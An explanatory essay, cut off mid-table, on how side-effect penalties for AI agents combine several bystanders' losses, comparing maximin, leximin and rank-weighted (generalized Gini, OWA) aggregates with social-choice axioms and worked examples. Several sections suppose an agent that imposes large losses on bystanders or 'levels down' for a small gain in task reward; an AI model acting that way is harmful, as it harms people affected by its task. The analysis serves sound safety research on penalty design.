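# Leximin, generalized Gini and ordered weighted averaging as refinements of maximin side-effect penalties

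## How a side-effect penalty combines several bystanders' losses, and what maximin leaves out

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent damages something the task description didn't mention. A standard example is a robot that breaks a vase standing on its shortest path. When the damage affects several people, the penalty has to combine their losses into one number. The designer can add the losses up, or penalise the agent only for the largest one. The second option is the maximin rule, so called because minimising the largest loss maximises the position of the worst-hit person.

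Maximin protects a single person whose loss other people's interests would outweigh in a sum, but it ignores everyone else's losses. Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's interests into one ranking, offers two ways to take those losses into account. Leximin breaks ties by comparing the next-largest loss. Rank-weighted sums count every loss and give larger ones more weight.

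### Policies, returns and penalties

Most research on side effects models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent takes an action a in state s, moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Some states are terminal, meaning the agent cannot leave them and receives no further reward.

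A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The transitions or the policy may be random, so we compare policies by their expected return. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return from s onwards. For example, if a kitchen robot receives −1 for every step and γ = 1, the value of a state is minus the expected number of steps remaining. Reinforcement learning methods let an agent find a good policy from experience, without a description of the transition function.

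A bystander, meaning a person or other agent whom the acting agent's behaviour affects but who does not direct it, also has an expected return. Saying that the agent has harmed a bystander requires a comparison. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes the comparison explicit by splitting a side-effect penalty into a baseline state and a measure of deviation from it. The paper traces some bad incentives to the baseline and others to the deviation measure. For example, an agent that has a reason to stop every irreversible change may interfere with what other people are doing. The simplest baseline is the initial state. Another, the inaction baseline, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. If a bystander's position would have worsened anyway, the initial-state baseline penalizes the agent for that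 decline and the inaction baseline does not.

Now suppose there are n bystanders. Write Vᵢ(π) for bystander i's expected return when the acting agent follows policy π, and bᵢ for the same bystander's expected return at the baseline. The loss of bystander i is

ℓᵢ(π) = max(0, bᵢ − Vᵢ(π)),

so a bystander who gains has a loss of zero. The acting agent then looks for the policy with the highest value of

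J(π) = R(π) − λ · A(ℓ₁(π), …, ℓₙ(π)),

where R(π) is the expected task reward, λ is a coefficient that sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task, and A is the aggregate that combines the losses. If A is the sum, every unit of loss counts the same whoever bears it. If A is the largest loss, the result is the maximin penalty.

With a single bystander there is no need to choose A, and some recent work covers only that case. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in gridworlds (simulated worlds made of squares) to increase one user's empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future states. They then measured how far a bystander's empowerment fell below its level under a reference assistant. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions,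 although the assistants did not aim to harm anyone. The most direct treatment of losses to several bystanders at once is a few years older.

### The formulas of *Be Considerate*

Earlier penalties mostly measured how the agent's actions changed its own future abilities. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead used the expected future returns of others in the environment. In one experiment from the revised 2022 conference version, cooking with peanuts contaminates a shared kitchen, and the next cook has an allergy. An agent that imagines only itself coming back takes one extra step to clean, and the allergic cook then cannot cook at all. An agent that uses the other cook's value function takes two extra steps and disinfects the kitchen, so the cook loses nothing.

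In the basic set-up, the acting agent works alone until it reaches a terminal state, and only then do the others act, following fixed policies. The acting agent receives α₁ times its task reward at every step. When it reaches a terminal state s′, it also receives γ · α₂ · F(s′), where F summarizes how well the others can do from there. The coefficient α₂ plays the same role as λ above. Because the extra term arrives only at the end, an agent that expects it to be bad may have an incentive never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen with the expected-return version of F if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is sure to terminate.

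To compute F the agent needs a set of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. These may belong to different bystanders, or they may be rival guesses about one person. The 2022 version compares three formulas:

- Expected return: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′).
- Worst case: F(s′) = min V(s′), taken over every V with positive probability.
- Falls only: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state.

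The expected-return and worst-case terms reward the agent for helping others as well as for not harming them. The falls-only term removes the reward for helping. Because min(V(s′), V(s₀)) equals V(s₀) − max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′)) and the agent cannot change V(s₀), maximising this term means minimising the probability-weighted sum of the amounts by which returns fall below their initial-state values. If each bystander has one value function and all are equally probable, that sum is the average loss.

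The 2021 preprint contains a further formula, for the agent who would be worst off:

F(s′) = minᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′).

Here Vᵢⱼ is the j-th guess about bystander i's value function, and αᵢ is a coefficient for that bystander, replacing α₂. The agent first averages over its guesses about each person and then takes the lowest result. The worst-case term does not average, so a single improbable guess under which someone does terribly can determine its value. Alamdari and colleagues took the idea from philosopher John Rawls's "Rawlsian" social welfare function, which measures how well a society does by the welfare of its worst-off member. They cited a 1974 article by the economist Amartya Sen that compares Rawls with Bentham. The 2022 version mentions the idea in two sentences and drops the formula, and neither version reports an experiment with it.

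There is, however, an experiment that comes very close. Six agents take turns in a gridworld that contains a doll. Each enters at its own entry point, wants to play with the doll and leave by the same way, and pays 1 for every step. The first agent learns where to leave the doll for the others, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, and its set of value functions contains exactly one for each agent, all equally probable. Alamdari and colleagues report these optimal behaviours:

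| Term added to the reward | Where the doll ends up |
|---|---|
| Expected return | As close as possible to most of the agents |
| Worst case | Where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest |
| Falls only | Where it was, because moving it would harm agent 6 |
| The acting agent's own future tasks | At the acting agent's own entry point |
| None | The agent walks off with it |

Since each agent has only one value function, the worst-case and worst-off terms have the same value when their coefficients are equal. The second row therefore shows what maximin does across persons, at least when it is applied to how well off people end up rather than how much they have lost. It favours the remote agent, whom the majority would outvote. The experiment is a qualitative illustration in one small world. It shows that the choice of aggregate can change behaviour, but not how often or by how much.

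The maximin penalty, λ times the largest loss, combines the minimum from the worst-case term with the baseline from the falls-only term. Both papers contain these parts but do not combine them. Neither paper goes much further into fairness. According to the 2021 paper's conclusion, separate coefficients for individuals open the way to mathematical fairness criteria, "though we do not explore this in great measure here".

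### Whether anyone has tried the repairs

No published side-effect experiment appears to have used leximin or rank weights to combine bystanders' losses. The closest work is *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), which restates the three formulas and proposes using the generalized Gini function, a kind of rank-weighted sum, to give larger coefficients to those with lower expected returns. The paper reports no experiment with that function.

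Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, translated the problem of minimising side effects on the agency of several independent agents at once into ordinary cost-minimising planning. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, added an empathy term and a side-effect penalty to the reward of an agent that must smash a vat to free someone trapped inside. The empathy term concerns the trapped person and the penalty concerns the vats, so the reward involves no ranking of people's losses.

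These rules are familiar in research on fair reinforcement learning, where they apply to the people the agent is supposed to serve. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives bounds on regret, the shortfall an agent accumulates while learning, for both minimum welfare and generalized Gini welfare. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) treats the generalized Gini function as an existing tool for learning a single fair policy when users' preferences are fixed. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) tests maximin in a simulated society of berry-pickers. An agent receives a bonus of 0.4 if it improves the minimum experience in the group and a deduction of 0.4 if it could have done so but chose another action.

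*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a third way to address concern for the worst-hit, without using ranks. The aim is for an AI system to preserve people's power to reach their goals. The proposal combines the power Iₕ of each person h into P = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξIₕ), where ξ is a positive parameter. People with little power dominate the sum, so the formula is averse to inequality, but each person's term depends only on their own power. The proposal is theoretical, and it too has not yet been tested in experiments.

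### Two defects of maximin

Suppose an agent can choose among three plans that earn the same task reward and impose the following losses on four bystanders, listed in the same order for each plan.

| Plan | Losses | Largest loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 9, 9 | 10 | 37 |
| B | 10, 1, 1, 0 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 9.9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.9 | 36.9 |

Plan B is at least as good as plan A for everybody and far better for three of the four bystanders, yet the maximin penalty is 10 for both. When two plans have the same largest loss, the other losses don't affect the comparison. Maximin therefore violates strong Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. It still satisfies the weaker principle that an outcome is better if everybody is better off, because the largest loss must fall when every bystander loses less.

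The penalty is only part of the objective, so when two plans have equal penalties, the task reward decides between them. If plan A saves the agent a single step, the agent takes plan A, and three people lose 9 each. Raising λ does not help, because both penalties are 10 and λ scales them equally.

The other defect appears in the choice between B and C. Maximin ranks C first because its largest loss is smaller by 0.1, even though the other three bystanders lose 8, 8 and 9 units more under C. That is 25 units in total, or 250 units of extra loss for each unit the worst-hit person is spared. This ratio has no upper limit, since C would still come first if a thousand more bystanders each lost nothing under B and 9 under C, or if the improvement shrank from 0.1 to 0.001. Maximin therefore gives the worst-hit bystander unlimited priority over the other bystanders, but not over the task. Reducing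 the largest loss by 0.1 lowers the penalty by only 0.1λ, so the agent will choose B if its task reward exceeds C's by more than 0.1λ.

Someone sympathetic to Rawls could defend unlimited priority by saying that the worst-hit person's claim should not give way to many smaller ones. That is plausible for some cases. Between losses of (10, 1, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 4, 4), maximin picks the second, even though its total loss is larger, and many people would agree. Plan C is harder to defend, because it barely helps the worst-hit person and increases the other three bystanders' losses until they are almost as badly off.

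The two defects need separate names because a rule can fix one without fixing the other. Leximin ranks B above A but still ranks C above B. A rank-weighted penalty with a positive weight on every rank also ranks B above A, and it puts a finite limit on the exchange rate.

Maximin treats plans with the same largest loss as equal, so it also doesn't penalize leveling down, which means making better-off people worse off without benefiting anyone. If plan B's losses rose to (10, 10, 10, 10), the bystanders would lose another 28 units in total, but the maximin penalty would stay at 10. A penalty on inequality, such as the gap between the largest and smallest loss, would reward the agent for this change, because the gap would fall from 10 to 0. Maximin doesn't reward it, but gives the agent no reason to avoid it either, so the agent would level down for any small convenience in reaching its goal.

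Such ties can also arise without a coincidence in the numbers. Suppose that one bystander will lose 10 whatever the agent does, perhaps because the task requires it, or because the baseline is the initial state and that person was going to become worse off anyway. Every plan then has a penalty of at least 10λ, and the agent can impose losses of up to 10 on each of the other bystanders without increasing the penalty. The more bystanders the penalty covers, the more likely it is that one of them faces such an unavoidable loss.

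## Leximin: breaking ties by the next-largest loss

Like maximin, leximin first compares the largest loss under each plan and ranks the plan with the smaller one as better. If the largest losses are equal, it compares the second-largest, then the third-largest, and so on until two losses differ. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin". A dictionary orders words in the same way, using the second letter only if the first letters agree.

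Write ℓ₍ₖ₎(x) for the k-th largest loss under plan x. Plan x is better than plan y if there is a rank k for which

ℓ₍ⱼ₎(x) = ℓ₍ⱼ₎(y) for every j < k, and ℓ₍ₖ₎(x) < ℓ₍ₖ₎(y).

If the two sorted lists agree at every rank, the plans are equally good. Leximin compares losses at the same rank, so the second-worst-hit bystander under x may be a different person from the second-worst-hit under y.

The losses were (10, 9, 9, 9) under plan A, (10, 1, 1, 0) under plan B and (9.9, 9, 9, 9) under plan C. A and B tie at 10, but their second-largest losses are 9 and 1, so leximin prefers B. It prefers C to B on the largest loss alone, because 9.9 is less than 10. The ranking is C, B, A. Leximin breaks the tie, but it still gives the worst-hit bystander unlimited priority over the others.

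### What the tie-breaking achieves

Leximin satisfies strong Pareto. Suppose nobody loses more under x than under y. The k people worst hit under x each lose at least ℓ₍ₖ₎(x), and they lose at least as much under y, so the k-th largest loss under y is at least ℓ₍ₖ₎(x). If somebody also loses less under x, the two ordered lists of losses must differ at some rank, and x has the smaller loss at the first rank where they differ, so leximin prefers x.

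Leximin therefore ranks leveling down as a change for the worse. For example, raising plan B's losses from (10, 1, 1, 0) to (10, 10, 10, 10) increases the second-largest loss from 1 to 10. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2001) point out in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* that neither maximin nor leximin ever justifies making people worse off merely to shrink the differences between them.

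Leximin also ignores unavoidable losses. If one bystander loses 10 under every plan, leximin ranks the plans as if that loss were absent, so the agent can no longer impose losses of up to 10 on everyone else without affecting the ranking. But leximin then gives unlimited priority to the person with the next-largest loss, so it ranks (10, 5, 5, 5) above (10, 5.1, 0, 0).

A more practical weakness is that leximin improves on maximin only when there is an exact tie. If plan A's largest loss were 9.999 instead of 10, leximin would rank A above B, and three people would again lose 9 each. An agent that estimates expected returns from experience will rarely get two exactly equal estimates, so leximin will usually choose the same plan as maximin.

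One obvious remedy, treating nearly equal losses as ties, can produce a cycle. Suppose three plans have losses (10, 3), (10.1, 2) and (10.2, 1), and differences of up to 0.15 count as ties. The second plan beats the first on the smaller loss, and the third beats the second in the same way. But the largest losses of the first and third plans differ by 0.2, too much for a tie, so the first beats the third. Rounding every loss to the nearest tenth before comparing avoids the cycle, but it is somewhat arbitrary, since 9.94 and 9.96 then count as different while 9.96 and 10.04 count as equal.

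### Why no single number represents leximin

Maximin ranks plans by a single number, the largest loss. No single number can reproduce leximin's ranking when losses can vary continuously, even with only two bystanders.

Suppose a penalty F is lower for one plan than for another exactly when leximin ranks the first plan higher. For every number t between 5 and 10, leximin ranks a plan with losses (t, 0) above one with losses (t, 1), so F(t, 0) < F(t, 1), and these two penalties are the endpoints of an interval. If s is a smaller number in the same range, leximin ranks (s, 1) above (t, 0). Then F(s, 1) < F(t, 0), so the interval for s ends before the interval for t begins. The intervals for different values of t therefore never overlap.

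Every interval on the number line contains a fraction, and intervals that don't overlap contain different fractions. So there would have to be at least as many fractions as there are real numbers between 5 and 10. But there are fewer, because one can number the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out, which is impossible for the real numbers in an interval. Therefore F does not exist.

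This matters for the side-effect objective J, which subtracts the aggregate of the losses from the task reward, so the aggregate has to be a number. If there are only finitely many plans, a designer can number them in leximin order, say 0 for C, 1 for B and 2 for A. But 0, 1 and 50 represent the same ranking equally well, so how much task reward the agent would give up to avoid plan A would depend entirely on which numbers the designer picked.

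One could also keep the maximin penalty and use the smaller losses only to break ties in J. This fails if plan A saves the agent even one step, because A then has a higher J than B and the smaller losses are ignored.

The designer could instead rank plans by the bystanders' losses first and use the task reward only to choose between plans with identical sorted losses. Doing nothing causes no losses relative to the inaction baseline, so the agent would refuse any task that caused a bystander any loss. A more usable rule requires a minimum task reward and applies leximin among the policies that reach it. The agent then chooses B over A whenever B meets the minimum, even if A is a step shorter. This requires a different kind of optimisation, usually with several rounds instead of one, and the designer has to decide how much task performance is enough.

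### Approximating leximin with steep weights

A weighted sum of the sorted losses is a number, and it can imitate leximin if the weights fall quickly enough. For four bystanders the penalty is

w₁ℓ₍₁₎ + w₂ℓ₍₂₎ + w₃ℓ₍₃₎ + w₄ℓ₍₄₎.

Any positive weights rank B above A. To rank C above B as well, the 0.1 that C saves at the first rank has to outweigh the extra 8, 8 and 9 at the other ranks:

0.1w₁ > 8w₂ + 8w₃ + 9w₄.

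If each weight is q times the next, dividing by 0.1w₁ gives 1 > 80/q + 80/q² + 90/q³, which holds only if q exceeds about 81. With q = 82 and w₁ = 1, the weights are roughly 1, 0.012, 0.00015 and 0.000002. If C's largest loss were 9.999, so that the worst-hit bystander lost only 0.001 less under C, q would have to exceed about 8,001.

If all losses lie between 0 and M and are multiples of a smallest step δ, a ratio of q = 1 + M/δ between successive weights is always enough to reproduce the leximin order. At the first rank where two sorted lists differ, the better plan gains at least δ times that rank's weight. At each later rank it can fall behind by at most M times the weight there. The later weights add up to less than 1/(q − 1) = δ/M of the weight at the deciding rank, so the later losses can't cancel the gain. For losses between 0 and 10 in steps of 0.1, q is 101. This is the same as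 counting each sorted loss in steps of 0.1 and reading the counts as the digits of a number in base 101, where a difference in an earlier digit outweighs any differences in later ones.

The smaller the differences that have to count, the steeper the weights must be, and no fixed ratio works for all differences. Rounding can also erase the smallest losses. With ten bystanders and q = 101, the first weight is about 10¹⁸ times the last, but double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits.

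Steep weights also give the less badly hit bystanders little protection when their losses are weighed against task reward. With q = 82, the penalties for A and B differ by only 0.099λ, although three people together lose 25 units more under A. If A saves one step worth 1 unit of reward, the agent will choose A unless λ is above about 10.1. This improves on maximin, under which no value of λ would make the agent choose B, but the largest loss must be penalized heavily before the others get any noticeable protection.

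### The axioms that single out leximin

Social choice theorists justify rules by listing axioms and proving which rules satisfy them. Sakamoto (2020) states the relevant axioms for levels of well-being in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, so the inequalities are reversed for losses. Let xᵢ be bystander i's loss under x, and write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y", x ≻ y for "x is better" and x ∼ y for "they are equally good".

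- Anonymity: if y contains the same losses as x but assigns them to different people, then x ∼ y.
- Strong Pareto: if xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every i, and xⱼ < yⱼ for some j, then x ≻ y.
- Hammond equity: if yᵢ > xᵢ ≥ xⱼ > yⱼ, and xₖ = yₖ for everyone else, then x ≽ y.
- Separability: let xᵢ = x′ᵢ and yᵢ = y′ᵢ for everyone in some group, and xⱼ = yⱼ and x′ⱼ = y′ⱼ for everyone outside it. Then x ≽ y if and only if x′ ≽ y′.

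Separability means that people whose losses are the same under both plans don't affect which plan is better, whatever those losses are. Hammond equity applies when person i loses more than person j under plan y and at least as much as j under plan x, and moving from y to x reduces i's loss and increases j's. The axiom treats this move as acceptable regardless of the size of either change.

In 1976 Peter Hammond proved that leximin is the only ordering that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. An ordering here is a ranking that compares every pair of plans and is transitive, so if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

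Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) gives a very short proof for two people, which can be adapted to losses as follows. By anonymity only the sorted losses matter, so let x₁ ≥ x₂ and y₁ ≥ y₂. If x₁ = y₁, strong Pareto decides by the second loss, just as leximin does. If x₁ < y₁ and x₂ ≤ y₂, strong Pareto again makes x better. The two losses conflict in the remaining case, where x₁ < y₁ but x₂ > y₂. Choose a number c between x₁ and y₁. Hammond equity makes the plan (c, x₂) at least as good as y, because it lowers the larger loss and raises the smaller one without reversing their order. Strong Pareto makes x better than (c, x₂). By transitivity x is better than y, which is the leximin answer.

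With more people, the same trick works one pair at a time. The following steps lead from plan B to plan C:

(10, 1, 1, 0) → (9.98, 9, 1, 0) → (9.96, 9, 9, 0) → (9.94, 9, 9, 9) → (9.9, 9, 9, 9).

Each of the first three steps reduces the worst-hit person's loss by 0.02 and makes one other person much worse off, so Hammond equity justifies it. Strong Pareto justifies the last step. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017) proved in *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* that one outcome is at least as good as another under leximin exactly when a finite series of such steps leads to it from the other. Each step must exchange people's positions, narrow a gap in Hammond's way, or improve one person's position.

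Hammond later showed that other principles also extend from two people to everyone in this way. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (1979) assumes that society chooses equitably, in some sense, whenever all but two people are indifferent. If people's welfare can take any form, and the choice between two options depends only on people's welfare under those two, then society also chooses equitably in that sense when everyone is affected. The result covers leximin and two weaker principles of justice due to the philosopher Patrick Suppes.

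### What leximin assumes about measurement

Hammond equity is a strong axiom to assume, but it can be derived instead. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) assumes that a planner can tell who is better off than whom but cannot compare the sizes of gains and losses. Formally, the ranking of options must stay the same when one strictly increasing function φ transforms everybody's welfare. The paper combines this condition with anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on people's welfare under those two.

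These axioms leave very little choice in a conflict between two people. In one case, the worse-hit person's loss falls from 10 to 9.9 while the other's rises from 1 to 9. In another, the worse-hit person's loss falls from 10 to 5 while the other's rises from 1 to 2. The four numbers come in the same order in both cases, so an increasing function can turn 10, 9.9, 9 and 1 into 10, 5, 2 and 1. The rule must therefore favor the same person both times, even though most people would judge the two cases differently.

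It cannot rank (9.9, 9) and (10, 1) as equally good either. If they were equally good, then (9.95, 9) would also be as good as (10, 1), because the order of the numbers is again the same. The plans (9.9, 9) and (9.95, 9) would then be equally good, which violates strong Pareto.

So either the worse-off person wins every such conflict or the better-off person does. The second possibility leads to leximax, which mirrors leximin but starts with the best-off person. d'Aspremont and Gevers excluded leximax with an axiom called minimal equity, which requires only that the rule is not leximax, so only leximin remains. They also proved that if the planner can compare gains and losses but not levels, anonymity, strong Pareto and independence leave only the utilitarian sum.

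This gives leximin a solid defence when only levels are comparable, because an exchange rate between one person's loss and another's then has no meaning. But an agent that computes expected returns has numerical losses, so if the bystanders' scales are comparable at all, it can compare differences as well as levels. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that a planner who can compare people's welfare would be limited to one kind of comparison, and they ended by asking which rules remain when both kinds are available.

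As Sakamoto reports, Gevers and Deschamps (1978) showed in *Leximin and utilitarian rules* that a rule satisfying strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity and a comparability condition must be either leximin or weakly utilitarian. The comparability condition requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone's welfare is multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same constant. A weakly utilitarian rule always ranks a plan with a smaller total loss higher, and can consider anything else only when the totals are equal.

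With four bystanders and the three plans above, this leaves two possible rankings. Leximin puts C first, then B, then A. Every weakly utilitarian rule puts B first with a total loss of 12, then C with 36.9 and A with 37. Any rule that gives the worst-hit person limited extra weight breaks at least one of the conditions.

Anyone who wants limited priority has to drop one of the conditions. Rank-weighted sums drop separability. Another option is to keep separability and add up a function of each person's loss, such as its square. The sum of squares ranks (3, 2.5) above (4, 0), since 15.25 is less than 16. Adding 10 to every loss reverses the order, since (13, 12.5) gives 325.25 and (14, 10) gives 296. This violates the comparability condition, but perhaps that isn't so bad for losses. A loss of zero means the agent has left someone no worse off than at the baseline, so there is some reason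 to treat zero as a fixed point rather than an arbitrary origin. The exponential formula that Heitzig and Potham proposed for people's power also violates the condition, because multiplying everyone's power by the same number can change its ranking, although adding a constant can't.

### Why maximin leaves the ties in place

Maximin also satisfies Hammond equity, but unlike leximin it is continuous. Continuity means that if a sequence of plans approaches x, and each of them is at least as good as y, then x is at least as good as y, and the same holds with "at most as good". Maximin is the only ordering that satisfies anonymity, Hammond equity, continuity and weak Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better if everybody is better off.

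Hammond equity, together with the other axioms, implies that a plan with a smaller largest loss is better. Plans A and B both have a largest loss of 10. Reducing every loss in A makes it better than B, however small the reduction, so continuity implies that A itself is at least as good as B. Increasing every loss in A makes it worse than B, however small the increase, so A is also at most as good as B. The two plans must therefore be equally good.

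Strong Pareto forbids this. Sakamoto uses a two-person example to show that no ordering satisfies Hammond equity, strong Pareto and continuity together. A designer who adopts Hammond equity must accept either maximin's indifference to the smaller losses or leximin's sudden jumps.

### Should one accept Hammond equity?

Hammond equity already assumes unlimited priority for the worse-off person in every conflict between two people, so Hammond's theorem can't be an argument for giving the worst-hit person that priority. In the first step from plan B towards plan C, one person loses another 8 units so that the worst-hit person can be spared 0.02. The step would still be acceptable under the axiom if the benefit were only 0.00002. The theorem adds that someone who accepts this trade between any two people must also accept it when many people lose.

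Sen split the assumption into two parts. One is an equity axiom for a society of two people, in which the worse-off person's interest prevails. The other is separability, which allows the same judgement in a larger society as long as everyone else is unaffected. Given independence and no restriction on the possible welfare rankings, together they imply that the worst-off person prevails against any number of others. Sen found the two-person axiom reasonable when nobody can compare the sizes of gains and losses, but doubted that one person should prevail against everyone else in a society of a billion. He also observed that this objection weakens as our notion of welfare differences becomes hazier, but it applies in full to an agent that calculates losses as numbers.

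Hammond equity may not reduce inequality. Gravel and colleagues note that bringing two people closer together may move them further from everyone else. For example, a change in losses from (100, 10, 0, 0) to (99, 98, 0, 0) satisfies the axiom because the gap between the first two people shrinks from 90 to 1, but the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people grows from 310 to 395. Gravel and colleagues consider leximin the right rule when only levels are comparable. They see no objection to using it with richer information, but say that it then expresses "a somewhat extreme view of inequality reduction".

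Tungodden (2000), in *Egalitarianism*, asks whether leximin is the only option for an egalitarian and distinguishes two answers to the objection that it demands too much. An egalitarian can give the worse-off limited priority in every conflict, or absolute priority in only some cases. Tungodden explores the second approach. A designer might, for example, reserve absolute priority for losses that endanger someone's life and allow ordinary trade-offs between delays and inconveniences.

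Limiting absolute priority to the right cases is harder than it seems. A natural proposal gives the worst-off person absolute priority only in conflicts with the best-off. Tungodden's working-paper version of *Egalitarianism* (1999) shows that this proposal is closely linked to leximin, characterizes both maximin and leximin using a condition of this kind, and argues that the condition is too strong for every plausible egalitarian view to include. Similarly, the maximin theorem still holds if Hammond equity applies only where one person is worst off and all the others are equally well off.

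There is a middle way between leximin and utilitarianism, at least for some sets of axioms. *Rawls versus Bentham* considers an equity axiom, an axiom about single transfers, and an axiom about pairs of transfers that permits some trade-offs. Leximin can violate the axiom about pairs of transfers, and utilitarianism can violate the equity axiom, but other rules can satisfy all three.

The best defence of leximin is probably that smaller losses to different people should not be added together. Nobody under plan C is as badly off as the worst-hit person under plan B, and a defender can say that three lesser complaints do not combine into one greater complaint. This is a serious reply to the objection that leximin ignores large numbers of people, but it does not help in a society of two, where leximin ranks losses of (9.9, 9) above (10, 1). Only one person bears the extra loss, so there is nothing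 to add up, and that person loses 8 more units to spare the worse-hit bystander 0.1. A defender of this ranking must hold that how badly off people are always takes priority over how much they gain or lose, whatever the amounts.

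## Rank-weighted penalties: ordered weighted averages and generalized Gini functions

A rank-weighted penalty sorts the bystanders' losses from largest to smallest, multiplies each by the weight for its rank, and adds the results. With two bystanders and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, losses of (9.9, 9) give a penalty of 9.6 and losses of (10, 1) give a penalty of 7. Leximin ranks the first pair as better because 9.9 is less than 10, but the rank-weighted penalty is lower for the second because reducing the larger loss by 0.1 does not make up for increasing the smaller one by 8.

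Very steep weights approximate leximin, as the previous section showed. The weights in this section fall gently enough for the smaller losses to matter.

### Definitions, and the change of sign

Economists and engineers use this formula under different names. On the engineering side, Yager (1988), in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*, introduced the ordered weighted average (OWA) for decisions that involve several criteria. It takes n numbers, sorts them as a₍₁₎ ≥ a₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ a₍ₙ₎, and returns

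OWA(a) = w₁a₍₁₎ + w₂a₍₂₎ + … + wₙa₍ₙ₎,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The weights (1, 0, …, 0) return the largest number, (0, …, 0, 1) the smallest, and equal weights the mean. If the numbers measure how well an option satisfies each criterion, then taking the smallest amounts to "and", since every criterion has to be satisfied, and taking the largest amounts to "or", since one is enough. Yager found that the operator's behaviour lies between these two. Later work measures the position by the "orness" of the weights, Σ(n − k)wₖ/(n − 1), which is 1 for the largest number, 1/2 for the mean and 0 for the smallest.

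The economists' version goes back to Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*. A generalized Gini function applies to utilities or incomes and sorts them in the opposite direction, starting with the worst-off person. Writing u[1] ≤ u[2] ≤ … ≤ u[n] for the sorted utilities, it is

W(u) = w₁u[1] + w₂u[2] + … + wₙu[n], with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0 and w₁ > 0.

D'Aspremont and Gevers define the family this way. Bossert and Dutta (2018), in *The Measurement of Welfare Change*, require the weights to be positive and strictly decreasing, which rules out maximin and the mean.

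To get a penalty, set each person's utility to minus their loss. The person with the lowest utility is then the person with the largest loss, so u[k] = −ℓ₍ₖ₎ and

W(−ℓ) = −(w₁ℓ₍₁₎ + w₂ℓ₍₂₎ + … + wₙℓ₍ₙ₎).

Maximising W therefore means minimising the sum in brackets. The sign and the sort order both change, but w₁ still applies to the worst-hit person. For losses, a generalized Gini function is an OWA whose weights never increase from the largest loss to the smallest, apart from a scale factor that makes the weights sum to 1. Rescaling them has the same effect as changing λ.

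The sort order is easy to get wrong in code. Most sorting functions put the smallest number first, so applying decreasing weights to the sorted losses gives the most weight to the person who loses least. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, losses of (10, 0) would then have a penalty of 3.3 and losses of (5, 5) a penalty of 5, so the agent would prefer to concentrate the harm on one person.

### The three plans again

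Give the four bystanders' losses the weights 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, so that each weight is half the one before. The penalties are

- A: (8·10 + 4·9 + 2·9 + 1·9)/15 = 9.53
- B: (8·10 + 4·1 + 2·1 + 1·0)/15 = 5.73
- C: (8·9.9 + 4·9 + 2·9 + 1·9)/15 = 9.48

Plan B has the lowest penalty. It beats A because the smaller losses now count, and it beats C because reducing the worst-hit person's loss by 0.1 lowers the penalty by only 0.05, while the others' extra losses raise it by 3.8. These weights fix both of maximin's defects in this example. Plan C would still have a higher penalty than B even if it spared the worst-hit person completely, since losses of (9, 9, 9, 0) have a penalty of 8.4.

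The plain sum also ranks B first, then C, then A. But it ranks (10, 1, 1, 0) above (5, 4, 4, 4), while the rank-weighted rule does the reverse, with penalties of 5.73 and 4.53. Moving from the first to the second halves the largest loss and raises the others by 3, 3 and 4 units. Maximin and leximin also choose (5, 4, 4, 4).

The difference also affects the full objective, where the penalty is weighed against task reward. If plan A saves the agent one step worth 1 unit of reward, the agent still chooses B as long as λ exceeds 1/3.8, or about 0.26. With the steep weights that imitate leximin on these plans, λ had to exceed about 10.1.

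As long as the order of the losses stays the same, one unit of loss to the worst-hit person counts as much as two units to the second, four to the third or eight to the fourth. Maximin and leximin put no limit on these exchange rates.

### Families of weights

The table gives six common choices and the penalties that follow for the three plans.

| Family | Weights for four bystanders | A | B | C |
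|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on the largest loss (maximin) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Equal weights (mean) | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 9.25 | 3 | 9.225 |
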